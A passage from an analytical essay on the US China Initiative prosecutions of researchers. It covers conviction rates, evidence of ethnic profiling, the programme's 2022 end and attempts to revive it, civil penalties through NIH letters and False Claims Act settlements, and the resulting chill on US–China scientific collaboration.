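| Every individual charged | 40 | 148 | 27% |
| Individuals within reach of the courts | 40 | 77 | 52% |
| Individuals whose cases had ended | 40 | 53 | 75% |
| Research integrity cases that had ended | 6 | 13 | 46% |

The first rate is a poor measure of the prosecutors' evidence. A Chinese military hacker who stays in China will never be convicted, however strong the case against him. Prosecutors know this when they indict him, but they may still want to name him publicly and make it risky for him to travel. The third rate is a better test of the evidence, but it leaves out 24 people who were within reach and still awaiting an outcome. The final rate for defendants within reach must lie between 52 per cent, if none of the 24 were later convicted, and 83 per cent, if all of them were.

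Even 75 per cent is low for the federal courts, where about 90 per cent of defendants pleaded guilty in 2018, according to the Pew Research Center. Academics account for much of the gap. Six of their cases had ended in a conviction or guilty plea and seven in a dismissal or acquittal. Lieber's conviction and the dismissal of Chen's charges, both within weeks of the count, added one case to each group, and Tao's last conviction was overturned in 2024. With so few cases, a couple of different outcomes would change the academics' conviction rate considerably, but that rate is far below the federal norm.

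A conviction rate also gives equal weight to every conviction, whether for a professor's false tax return or the theft of an engine design. Defendants who pleaded guilty often did so to lesser charges than they originally faced.

### The case for the programme

Supporters can point to serious thefts that prosecutors proved. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal aviation technology from American companies, including GE Aviation's jet engine designs. He had been arrested in Belgium, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In the Micron case, which Sessions announced in 2018, the Taiwanese company United Microelectronics pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but a judge acquitted the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

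These cases show that the underlying problem is real, but they are weaker evidence of what the China Initiative achieved. American officials had announced Xu's extradition three weeks before Sessions launched the programme, and investigators must have built the Micron case before the launch. The department would presumably have prosecuted both without the programme.

House Republicans called the initiative "a vital tool" for prioritising cases of intellectual property theft backed by the Chinese state. On this view, it helped by coordinating the 94 local US attorneys' offices, which choose most of their own cases and mostly have little experience with Chinese intelligence. That is plausible, but without official data nobody can say how many theft cases the programme added.

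The FBI's description of the threat has hardly changed since 2018. On 18 November 2026 its deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a House committee that all 55 of the bureau's field offices had open investigations into Chinese economic espionage. He also reported 75 China-related arrests under the FBI's current leadership, according to Outlook India's *US Indicts Chinese Woman Accused Of Gathering Intelligence For Beijing* (2026). These figures measure the FBI's activity rather than how much China steals, because investigations can end without charges and arrests without convictions.

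Officials also justified the programme by saying that 80 per cent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 per cent of trade secret cases had at least some connection to China. A study by Andrew Kim, a lawyer and visiting scholar at the South Texas College of Law Houston, seems to contradict both figures. He examined cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020 and found that just under half of the defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China, MIT Technology Review reported.

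The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 80 per cent figure covers only the narrower offence, which requires a foreign government to benefit, so it leaves out thefts by one American company from another. The 60 per cent figure covers cases with any "nexus" to China, which could be much weaker than an allegation that China would benefit. Kim counted defendants under both offences and recorded who was supposed to benefit. His figure is the better guide to the law as a whole, though it still shows China as by far the most important alleged foreign beneficiary.

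The programme probably also improved disclosure. The University of California's stricter advice to NASA applicants is one sign of this, and researchers who have read about Lieber have a reason to fill in the form. This effect is difficult to separate from pressure by the funding agencies, which were tightening their own rules in the same years. Agencies can also improve disclosure without arrests by writing clearer forms.

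### Did prosecutors single out people of Chinese descent?

Of the 148 individuals in the reporters' database, 130 (88 per cent) were of Chinese heritage. They included American citizens as well as people from mainland China, Taiwan and elsewhere. This share does not by itself prove profiling, because a programme aimed at China's government will find many Chinese defendants, and Chinese talent programmes recruited heavily among scientists of Chinese origin. Testing for profiling would require knowing how many other scientists had undisclosed foreign posts but were not prosecuted, and nobody has that number.

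Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act allow a better comparison, because they include many defendants with no link to China. In an earlier article, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, Kim inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names and found that people of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of those charged from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. The increase came well before Sessions's speech, so the initiative cannot have started it.

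Kim's later study looked at how the cases ended, because a group's larger share of defendants might only mean that more of its members were stealing. Defendants of Chinese heritage were significantly less likely to be convicted than others, which is what one would expect if prosecutors had charged them on weaker evidence. The Committee of 100, the Chinese-American civic group that published the study, adds in its summary, *New Research Shows Significant Racial Disparities Against Chinese and Asians*, that the Justice Department was much more likely to publicise a case when the defendant had an Asian name.

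The economists Fang and Li found that when prosecutors charged someone with stealing from a publicly listed company, the company's share price reacted much less if the defendant was of Chinese descent. Investors apparently thought these thefts mattered less, which again suggests that prosecutors were bringing weaker or more trivial cases. Fang and Li concluded that ethnic prejudice may have tainted the department's decisions. Their sample had 253 cases and 384 individual defendants, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*.

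This is the best statistical evidence for profiling, but it has some weaknesses. Researchers guessed ethnicity from names, which misses some people and misclassifies others. A lower conviction rate could partly reflect defendants who stayed in China, unless a study excludes them. Investors may also care less about a theft by a distant foreign firm than about one by a direct rival, however strong the evidence is.

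These studies also differ from the academic cases because they cover trade secret charges, mostly from before the initiative, whereas Hu, Chen and Tao were accused of false statements and grant fraud. A lawful connection to a Chinese university is enough for an investigator to start a disclosure case. Scientists born or trained in China are more likely to have such connections, so these cases could fall mainly on them even if no official was prejudiced.

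That makes the shift from theft cases to paperwork cases central to the dispute over profiling. The department began by prosecuting theft, which is a crime whoever benefits, but within two years it was mainly announcing cases in which the first sign of guilt was a Chinese affiliation. The failed trials suggest that such an affiliation was an unreliable sign. The prosecutions were also very hard on the accused. Chen spent 371 days under investigation and indictment, which he called a "living hell", according to Samson.

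### What Matthew Olsen changed

Matthew Olsen became head of the Justice Department's National Security Division in November 2021 and soon ordered a review of the initiative. On 23 February 2022, in a speech published as *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he announced that it was over. He had concluded that it was "not the right approach".

Olsen gave two reasons. Russia, Iran and North Korea were using many of the same methods as China, so he wanted a strategy that covered all hostile states. The programme was also frightening scientists and reducing trust in the department among Asian Americans, whom China's government itself often targets. Olsen still agreed with the FBI's view of China. He said the country "stands apart" from the others and promised to be "relentless" in defending the United States against it.

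He said he believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. But he also said that by grouping cases under the name of one country, the department had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China or viewed people with ties to China differently.

Olsen's statement about prosecutors' motives does not establish that there was no profiling, although some accounts treat it as such a finding. He described the review as "forward-looking" and aimed at deciding whether the programme still served the department's needs. In his speech, he did not compare how prosecutors had treated defendants of different backgrounds. His statement is also compatible with the studies by Kim and by Fang and Li, since prosecutors who sincerely fear Chinese espionage may accept weaker evidence of it because of that fear.

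His practical changes were aimed at the academic cases:

- The National Security Division would take "an active supervisory role" in investigations and prosecutions about research security, which gave Washington more control over local prosecutors.
- Before deciding how to proceed, it would assess the evidence of intent and materiality and ask whether the case had a connection to national or economic security.
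- It would consider whether civil or administrative remedies were more appropriate than a criminal charge.
- A scientist who voluntarily corrected an old omission and settled the matter with the funding agency would have a strong argument against prosecution.

The cases against Hu and Chen had failed over intent and materiality, so stricter review might well have stopped both. It probably would not have stopped the case against Lieber, who had lied to investigators. The new policy did not end every pending case, and prosecutors took Tao to trial the following month.

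Olsen's policy, like the programme it replaced, rested on prosecutorial discretion. It gave defendants no new rights, and a later head of the division could abandon it as easily as Olsen had ended the initiative.

### Attempts to bring it back

House Republicans have tried to restore the programme through separate legislation and through an instruction in the committee report that accompanies the Justice Department's annual budget. In such reports, the committee explains how it wants an agency to use its money. The reports do not have the force of law, but agencies usually comply because they need the committee's goodwill the next year.

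A first bill, H.R. 1398, reached the House floor on 10 September 2024, where Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, led the debate for its supporters, according to the Congressional Record (2024). The House passed it the next day, but the Senate never voted on it.

Attempts to restore the initiative through the budget came closer to success in 2025. The House report for fiscal 2026, which accompanied *H.R. 5342* (2025), called ending the China Initiative "deeply irresponsible" and repeated the 80 and 60 per cent figures. It directed the National Security Division to re-establish an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence aimed at American businesses, research institutions and universities. The division would have had to pay for the office "within funds provided", with no extra money. The House Select Committee on China's *China Select's Week-in-Review* presented the measure as a formal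 restart of the initiative.

The House Appropriations Committee approved the package by 34 votes to 28 in September 2025. Its chairman, Tom Cole of Oklahoma, defended the instruction as necessary to stop China from stealing technology. The 24 members of Congress who signed the letter from Judy Chu, a California Democrat, replied that the end of the initiative had not stopped federal agencies from countering Chinese espionage. They also pointed out that Congress had rejected similar language in each of the two previous budgets.

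In January 2026, Congress again left the instruction for the department to revive the programme out of the final budget and its accompanying text, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026). The forum, which represents scientists and campaigned against the language, credited a letter from more than 1,000 academics and another from over 80 organisations, though its account naturally stresses its own side's efforts. House negotiators also had to agree on a text with the Senate, and an instruction that had failed twice before was easy to give up.

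Gooden's new bill, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025), or H.R. 1468, would go further than the budget language. Introduced in February 2025, it would create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, inside the National Security Division. The department would have to keep it separate from its work on other hostile states and reserve resources for it, except in exceptional circumstances. That would undo the merger central to Olsen's strategy. The law would keep the programme in force for six years, so an attorney general could not close it simply by announcing its end.

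The bill would not create any new crimes. It gives priority to trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and does not mention grant applications. But it revives the 2018 goal of an enforcement strategy for "nontraditional collectors", including university researchers. The bill defines a collector as someone outside the intelligence profession who gathers sensitive technology or information "on behalf of, or for the benefit of," a foreign government. The words "for the benefit of" do not clearly require that the government asked for anything, and the bill does not define "sensitive". Nobody could be convicted under the definition, since it only sets priorities. But it could influence agents' choices about whom to investigate, and most of the academic cases began with such choices.

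The attorney general would have to report to Congress every year on subjects including the programme's progress and resources, coordination with the FBI and China's use of AI to steal secrets. The report would not have to include the number of people charged, any information about who they were or the outcomes of their cases. Unless the department volunteered those figures, outsiders would again have to count the cases themselves.

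The House Judiciary Committee sent an amended version of the bill to the full House on 15 June 2026. Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, listed no vote in either chamber as of 17 June. Like Webster's bill on the Wolf Amendment, this bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Ten days after the committee acted, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on Chinese espionage. The two parties disagreed more about the response than about the threat. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, had signed Chu's letter against reviving the initiative, but he called China's theft of intellectual property "undisputed", according to the transcript published by the U.S. House (2026). John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, described the initiative as part of a history that included the Chinese Exclusion Act and the internment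 of Japanese Americans, according to Legis1. The comparison reflects how the programme felt to many people who were not charged under it, although, unlike the initiative, those earlier measures openly targeted a whole people by law.

The fiscal 2027 budget offers another chance to restore the China Initiative. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 and reported it two days later as *H.R. 8845* (2026), with a new committee report, H. Rept. 119-652. The committee's announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), promises "strong support" for the National Security Division and continued research security efforts against China. It does not mention the China Initiative, but the committee report could still contain an instruction to restore it, as the House's report did the year before.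 Any such instruction would have to survive negotiations with the Senate.

An attorney general could also restart the programme without Congress, as Sessions did when he started it. Some defence lawyers believe it has in effect returned without the name. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports their claim that the government has stepped up its pursuit of Chinese researchers.

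## Penalties without a criminal conviction

Lawyers who see a new China Initiative are mostly describing cases that will not go before a jury. Clay Zhu, a California attorney, told a panel in June 2026 that the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which he described as less visible and more effective, according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. An agency can withhold a grant, pressure a scientist's employer, sue to recover its money or refuse a visa, and each of these requires much less proof than prosecutors needed against Hu and Tao.

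### Letters from the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its grants to universities and hospitals rather than to individual scientists, and it cannot dismiss a professor. When its staff began to suspect in 2018 that scientists on its grants were hiding Chinese positions and funding, they wrote to the institutions. The institutions then had to investigate their own employees and answer to a funder they depended on. NIH sent about 180 letters to more than 60 institutions in the early phase, and some universities quietly let scientists go and refunded the grant money, as Hou reported in *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH*. By June 2020, 54 scientists had lost their jobs, according to Science's *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe*.

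NIH staff publish a running tally, and the latest version, *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026), covers cases through 12 June 2026.

| Stage or outcome | Scientists |
|---|---|
| Named in allegations since 2017 | 721 |
| NIH contacted the institution | 273 |
| NIH found a serious violation | 236 |
| NIH found no violation | 10 |
| Removed from NIH grants | 179 |
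| Dismissed or resigned (included in the 179) | 122 |
| Convicted of a crime | 3 |

The three convicted were Lieber, Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University and Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University. About 40 scientists lost or left their jobs for every one who was convicted.

NIH staff found half of the 273 cases by comparing grant documents with published papers. Another 85 came from self-disclosure and 53 from the FBI. China was the country of concern in 89 per cent of the cases, and 74 per cent of the scientists had described themselves as Asian, which NIH attributes to China's recruiting efforts.

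These figures are good evidence that many scientists did leave out foreign ties. NIH found an undisclosed talent programme award in 140 cases, and such an award is difficult to forget. But NIH both made the accusations and judged them, and its tally does not show whether the forms had clearly asked for the missing information, which is the question on which the case against Chen failed. Expectations were also changing. In May 2020, according to a lawsuit discussed below, a Northwestern University official told a researcher that NIH wanted transparency "far beyond what has been the standard practice prior to 2018".

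Universities could not always check the evidence against their own staff. In a commentary published by the Committee of 100 (2021), a university research official wrote that a federal agency had asked him to investigate a professor it suspected of holding a post at a Chinese institute. He searched the web and found only openly published joint papers. The agency then produced images of web pages that he had been unable to open, and it never explained how it had accessed them.

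The NIH campaign peaked in 2019 and has since slowed. Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2025), in the July 2025 edition of *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, counted 667 scientists named and 263 cases taken to institutions. By June 2026, 54 more scientists had been named but only 10 more cases had been taken to institutions, so NIH now raises few of the new names with employers.

Institutions have repaid or agreed to repay $39.6 million in 55 cases. The Justice Department was involved in the final resolution of only six, worth $17.7 million. NIH secured about $21.9 million administratively in the other 49.

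### Jane Wu and Northwestern University

Jane Wu was a neuroscientist at Northwestern's medical school in Chicago and had been an American citizen since 2000. NIH began investigating her ties to China in 2019, when she was working on six of its grants. Prosecutors never charged her, and NIH cleared her in 2023, according to Feng (2026, *Family sues after researcher's death, alleging university's probe led to suicide*). Wu took her own life in July 2024, aged 60. NIH declined to discuss the investigation with Feng.

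*Estate of Dr. Jane Wu v. Northwestern University* (2025), a complaint filed in the Circuit Court of Cook County, gives her family's account of the years between. It alleges that Northwestern had approved Wu's contacts in China before it questioned her about them. It also alleges that in October 2020 the university barred her from applying for new grants and began transferring her existing ones to white male colleagues, who agreed in writing that the arrangement was temporary.

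The estate objects mainly to how Northwestern treated Wu after NIH had finished its inquiry. It alleges that the dean cut her salary in December 2023 because she lacked research funding, although Northwestern itself had taken her grants away. The university did not return one of the grants, which ran until August 2025. In May 2024, a month before a deadline for new NIH applications, it told her it would close her laboratory. According to the complaint, campus and city police removed her from her office in handcuffs on 23 May, and Northwestern had her admitted to a psychiatric unit against her will. The estate calls the university's treatment a substantial and decisive factor in her death.

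Northwestern "vehemently denies" the allegations. Feng saw emails in which Wu begged to keep her laboratory space, which support part of the family's account. Feng also reported that Northwestern had accused Wu of barricading herself in the laboratory. The complaint is unreliable on at least one point of background. It says that no conviction for espionage or theft of intellectual property had been proven or retained by February 2022, but a jury had convicted Xu Yanjun three months earlier.

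In July 2026 Judge Jonathan Clark Green refused to dismiss eight of the nine counts, including discrimination by national origin and false imprisonment, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Judge Largely Denies Northwestern’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Northwestern had argued that Wu's estate had no claim to inherit because she brought none while she was alive, and that sending someone to a psychiatric hospital on reasonable grounds cannot be false imprisonment. Green accepted neither argument and told the family to amend the ninth count, as the Chinese-language World Journal reported in *西北大學撤訟遭駁回 華裔教授吳瑛歧視案續審*. He has not found that the allegations are true, because at this stage a judge decides only whether they would justify a claim if they were. The two sides were due to begin exchanging evidence after a hearing on 27 August.

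Other employers responded differently to similar inquiries. *Academics demand apology for scientist investigated for China ties but never charged* (Udesky, 2026) describes two scientists under investigation who were colleagues of Arnold Strauss, a retired cardiologist who knew Wu. Their institution gave them money and emotional support and dealt with NIH for them. One still lost his grants and returned to China, but the other kept working. MIT gave Chen legal help. But Yale suspended the cell biologist Haifan Lin while he was reportedly under investigation, according to CAUT, a Canadian association of university teachers. What happens to a scientist in an NIH inquiry therefore depends partly on whether the employer is willing to wait for the result.

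### The University of Delaware and the False Claims Act

The government can also sue the university for triple damages under the False Claims Act. It only has to show that its allegations are more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal case. The university must have made the false claim knowingly, but that includes reckless disregard of the truth, so it can be liable for failing to check whether its claim was true.

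In December 2024, the University of Delaware settled allegations that it had falsely certified that it would not use a 2020 NASA grant to collaborate with China. NASA requires this certification because of the Wolf Amendment. The government based its claim on the Chinese ties of one investigator, Xiao-Hai Yan, who also taught at Xiamen University. NASA's inspector general and the US attorney in Delaware investigated together, and the university settled before anyone filed a lawsuit.

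The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* sets restitution at $357,790, and the university paid $715,580 in total, twice that amount. If the government had won at trial with the same estimate of its loss, it could have recovered up to three times that estimate, or $1,073,370, before penalties. The university therefore paid two-thirds of the maximum damages and avoided the cost of a trial.

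The first number, the government's loss, is the hardest to establish, and the other amounts are multiples of it. The agreement does not explain how the $357,790 was calculated. The government could argue that NASA may not lawfully pay for bilateral work with China, so its loss is every dollar it spent on such work, however good the results. A university could reply that NASA got the research it had paid for, or that only the money spent on one investigator's part of the project was affected. If that part cost $60,000 of a $300,000 grant, triple damages would be $900,000 if the loss is the whole grant and $180,000 if it is only the investigator's part.

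A court might also have questioned whether the certification was false. The university had promised not to spend NASA's money on collaboration with China, but the agreement says the promise was false because Yan was affiliated with China. It does not describe any joint work with Xiamen that NASA paid for. Judge Varlan had seen the same difference between holding a post and collaborating on a project in the evidence against Hu. The Select Committee has since added that Yan was scientific lead on a small Chinese radar satellite while he held American research funding. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* says that the overlap raises questions about whether the American research helped China, but does not show that it did.

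Delaware would have struggled to claim that it didn't know about the relationship with Xiamen, though. WHYY's *University of Delaware to pay $716K to settle claims* reports that the partnership dated from 2008 and that a 2019 university publication described the joint remote-sensing centre Yan directed, which had equipment and students in both countries. The university allegedly did not disclose the relationship to NASA's grant officers.

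In announcing the settlement, US Attorney David Weiss said agencies need such disclosures to decide whether to fund a project. The U.S. Department of Justice's *University of Delaware Failed to Disclose Professor’s Foreign Government Ties* calls the claims "allegations only", and the university admitted nothing. The government kept the right to bring criminal charges, pursue individuals and bar the university from federal awards. The university promised to help the government investigate anyone the agreement did not release.

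### Other universities that paid

Ohio State University settled a second NASA case in August 2026. The government alleged that C.K. Shum, a former professor who led a NASA-funded project, had listed his Chinese posts in annual reports to his department since at least 2014. The university discovered in 2019 that he had joined Thousand Talents but allegedly did not tell NASA or the National Science Foundation until 2023, according to The College Fix's *Ohio State U. to pay $2.1M*. Ohio State denied the allegations and said it had voluntarily reported a faculty member's affiliation, Higher Ed Dive reported.

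Ohio State had repaid $254,661 in January 2024 and agreed to pay another $1,884,631. The agreement classifies the whole $2.1 million as restitution, according to The College Investor, so the university paid no multiple of damages. In return, it got less protection than Delaware did, because the government kept the right to sue it under the False Claims Act.

Some settlements cover many researchers. Stanford paid $1.9 million to settle allegations about foreign support for 12 faculty members in proposals to five agencies, according to WTTL's *Stanford False Claims Act Settlement*. The University of Maryland paid $500,000 to settle allegations about proposals to the National Science Foundation and the Army, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *University of Maryland, College Park Agrees to Pay $500,000 to Resolve Allegations*.

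The government can also recover money through civil claims after a prosecution fails. Prosecutors dropped their criminal case against Qing Wang, a Cleveland Clinic researcher, in 2021. Three years later, the clinic repaid $3.6 million in grants and paid a penalty of almost the same size over his alleged Chinese support, according to Report on Research Compliance (2024). NIH contended that it would not have made the grants if it had known about the support. Wang's former lawyer, Peter Zeidenberg, was surprised that the government had recovered the money.

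### Debarment and letters from Congress

An agency can suspend or debar a person or an institution without a conviction. For a large research university, this threat is far more serious than a $700,000 bill. In his foreword to the Select Committee's report on NASA, Frank Wolf called for "criminal, civil, and administrative remedies" against universities that violate his amendment.

Members of Congress cannot debar anyone, but they can name a scientist in a public letter or report without holding a hearing, and agencies may act on what they publish. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported on about 1,400 papers that linked Pentagon-funded research to Chinese partners. According to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* (2026), Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, ordered damage assessments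 of selected cases from its reports on 9 December. He also told the department to develop automated vetting and continuous monitoring where practicable. The College Fix reported that in the summer of 2026 the department ordered 30 universities to review their foreign collaborations immediately.

A researcher whose paper appears in a committee report can come under government review before anyone has decided that the paper broke a rule. Even if the review clears the researcher, a search for their name will still turn up the original accusation.

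### Visas and questioning at the border

The government can also keep foreign researchers out of the country. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that supported China's policy of using civilian research for its military. Joe Biden kept the order in force. Consular officers decide whether an applicant falls under it, and American courts almost never review a refusal.

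Border officers can question citizens, though they cannot refuse them entry. Federal agents first interrogated Gang Chen in 2020, when he returned from a trip to China, Egypt and Morocco, a year before they arrested him. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, says that many of his current clients have been stopped at the border or had their homes searched. Seth reported that most of them have not faced charges.

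Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher, died at the University of Michigan in March 2026, shortly after being questioned by federal officers. The timing has alarmed other researchers but does not establish why Wang died.

### The Michigan and Indiana cases

The best-known arrests of 2025 and 2026 involved biological samples rather than grant forms. Yunqing Jian of the University of Michigan pleaded guilty to smuggling a common plant fungus and making false statements, and the government deported her after five months in custody. Chengxuan Han, who had mailed packages from China before coming to work in a Michigan laboratory, pleaded no contest to similar charges in September 2025. She spent three months in jail before her deportation.

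Prosecutors then charged three more Chinese scholars at Michigan. They accused Xu Bai and Fengfan Zhang of conspiring to help Han with her packages, and Zhiyong Zhang of making false statements. The packages mostly contained tiny transparent worms that biologists use in experiments. All three men spent more than three months in jail. On 5 February 2026 a judge dismissed the charges at the Justice Department's request, and they went home to China.

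Defence lawyers told the AP that the Chinese consulate in Chicago had intervened. One of them, Ray Cassar, had been negotiating a plea to a minor offence when he heard that the two governments were in serious talks about the men. The US attorney's office in Detroit would not comment on China's role or explain why it dropped the case. The dismissal is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, since prosecutors may have given up a case they could have won.

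Agents arrested Youhuang Xiang, a research scholar at Indiana University, at Chicago's O'Hare airport in November 2025. They accused him of smuggling *E. coli* samples and concealing his membership of the Chinese Communist Party. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was back in China soon afterwards.

Some of these scientists did break the law. Researchers have to declare biological material so that inspectors can check it, and Cassar conceded that Han's packages lacked proper labels, probably because she did not want inspectors to delay them. It is much less clear that the scientists put anyone in danger. Roger Innes, an Indiana University expert who examined the evidence for Jian's lawyers, said there had been no risk to anyone in the United States. Bai and the two Zhangs left without a conviction, and their only punishment was detention.

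### Is there a "China Initiative 2.0"?

Fisher thinks the country is "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a large rise in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. His experience as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer makes the claim somewhat more credible, but he sees only the people who need a lawyer, and he gave no count. The NIH figures suggest otherwise, although they cover only one agency and exclude searches and border stops.

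Officials defend the individual measures as ordinary protection of security and public money. After the Michigan arrests, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said the government must be vigilant when foreign nationals try to "advance a malicious agenda". NIH told Udesky that its oversight ensures grantees spend taxpayers' money properly and still allows appropriate international work. After the Delaware settlement, a NASA investigator said her office was "aggressively pursuing" people who conceal foreign affiliations.

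These answers do not address the lawyers' complaint that the government can now do much of the harm the old programme did without proving a crime. The settlements and the NIH tally support that part of the complaint. There is much less evidence that the total number of investigations has risen, and this will probably remain the case without official figures.

### Why universities forbid more than the law does

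A university that allows a lawful project with a Chinese partner gains little if the project goes well. If an agency later decides the project broke a rule, the university may have to repay twice the grant. Suppose a university receives $500 million a year in federal research money, and one of its professors wants to write a paper with a colleague in Nanjing. If the paper had a one in 10,000 chance of costing the university a year's federal funding, the expected loss would be $50,000. The professor would get most of the benefit, so a cautious administrator would refuse permission even if they believed the paper was legal.

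Unclear rules make universities more inclined to refuse collaborations with Chinese researchers. Ropes & Gray advises universities to consider checking at least five to ten years of their faculty's publications for Chinese co-authors. A university that thinks NASA is wrong to apply the Wolf Amendment to Chinese universities could challenge the agency in court, but it would risk its grants, whereas avoiding Chinese co-authors has almost no downside for it.

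Universities now have more trouble arguing that an omission was immaterial. Under a presidential order of April 2025, compliance with the rules on disclosing foreign funding may be material to a university's eligibility for grants, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities*. Some new grant certifications also cover the whole institution instead of a single project. A judge would still look at how an agency actually treats violations when deciding materiality.

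Internal disclosures can also be used against a university. Shum had told his department about his positions in China for years, and the government used those reports as evidence of what Ohio State knew. A university that collects such information has to read it, compare it with every grant application and pass it to the right agency. If it lacks the staff for that, the safest policy is to discourage researchers from having ties to China.

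Universities have so far lost very little by being too cautious, because a professor who gives up a lawful collaboration rarely has grounds to sue. Wu's estate is trying to hold Northwestern liable for its treatment of Wu, whom NIH had cleared. If the estate wins substantial damages, university lawyers will have to weigh the risk of punishing an innocent researcher against the risk of offending a funding agency.

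## How far the measures reduced collaboration

A researcher deciding whether to work with a Chinese colleague weighs much the same risks and benefits as her university's lawyers do. One more joint paper offers her a modest benefit and a small chance of ruining her career, and the rules are too unclear for her to estimate that chance.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a chemist with a federal grant values another paper with a colleague in Wuhan at $5,000, counting the time it saves her and what it adds to her reputation. An investigation would cost her $3 million in lost earnings and legal fees. All the numbers in this example are invented. If she thinks the paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an investigation, the expected cost is $3,000 and she goes ahead. At 1 in 500, the expected cost is $6,000 and she declines, even though the paper is legal.

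An unclear rule makes her even more cautious. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 100. Her expected cost is then $600 or $30,000, an average of $15,300, which is about three times what the paper is worth to her. If an official could assure her that the chance was not 1 in 100, she would write the paper.

She also leaves out of her decision what the paper is worth to everyone else. It might save other laboratories $50,000 of work, but she would bear all the risk and receive little of that benefit.

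The actual risk to an honest researcher seems low. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) identified 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. Even if all 273 scientists whose employers NIH had contacted by June 2026 belonged to this group, only about 1 in 130 of its members faced an inquiry, and the ten whom NIH cleared make up about 1 in 3,500. These ratios are crude because many of the 35,140 probably had no NIH grant, which means the risk was higher for those who did, and because the count leaves out most FBI interviews and border stops. But they suggest that scientists who had disclosed everything were frightened more by how much they could lose than by how likely they were to lose it.

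### What scientists said they feared

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire*, published in PNAS in 2023. Of those who answered, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China and 42 per cent were afraid of conducting research. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

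The survey probably overstates the fear. There is no national list of Chinese-origin scientists from which to draw a random sample, so Xie and colleagues relied on volunteers, and frightened people have more reason to volunteer. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which was founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. They warn that the way respondents were selected and respondents' wish to give the expected answer would both exaggerate the harm. The timing may have added to this, because Charles Lieber's conviction, the dismissal of Chen's case and the end of the China Initiative all came while the survey was open.

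Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li's 2021 report for the Committee of 100 and the University of Arizona drew on a survey of 1,949 Chinese and non-Chinese researchers at leading American universities. About 51 per cent of the Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of surveillance by the American government, compared with 12 per cent of the others, according to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). General unease about politics would not explain a gap that large.

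*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Lee and Li's survey, 16 per cent of scientists who had worked with China in the previous three years had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, which 61 per cent gave, was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. This is the most direct evidence linking the programme to abandoned projects, although it depends on people's own accounts of their motives. The survey also shows that far more scientists worried about collaborations than ended or suspended one.

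Closing the China Initiative could not have removed all the fear recorded in Xie and colleagues' survey, because investigations were not its only source. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent of respondents cited investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 per cent cited anti-Asian hatred and violence. In the previous year, during the pandemic, 83 per cent had been insulted outside work. Fear of doing research still predicted a wish to leave the country after the researchers adjusted for such insults.

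### Grants not sought, or not won

In a survey by Xie and colleagues, 45 per cent of respondents who had held federal grants said they now wished to avoid applying for them. Among the 445 people who intended to avoid applying, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 per cent feared that their Chinese collaborations would bring them under suspicion. The greater fear of mistakes on forms was reasonable, since prosecutions had been built on disclosure forms.

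Scientists who say they intend to avoid grants may still apply for them. Xie and colleagues note that applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 17 per cent between 2011 and 2020, and by 28 per cent among Asian American scientists. The difference fits their argument, but most of that period came before the China Initiative.

Grant records give a firmer result. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013. They matched 6,926 of these scientists with 13,685 similar ones whose foreign co-authors all worked outside China. Using a method called *difference-in-differences*, they compared how much each group's funding changed after tensions rose and treated the gap between the two changes as the effect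 of those tensions. This is reliable only if the two groups' funding would have changed in the same way had tensions not risen.

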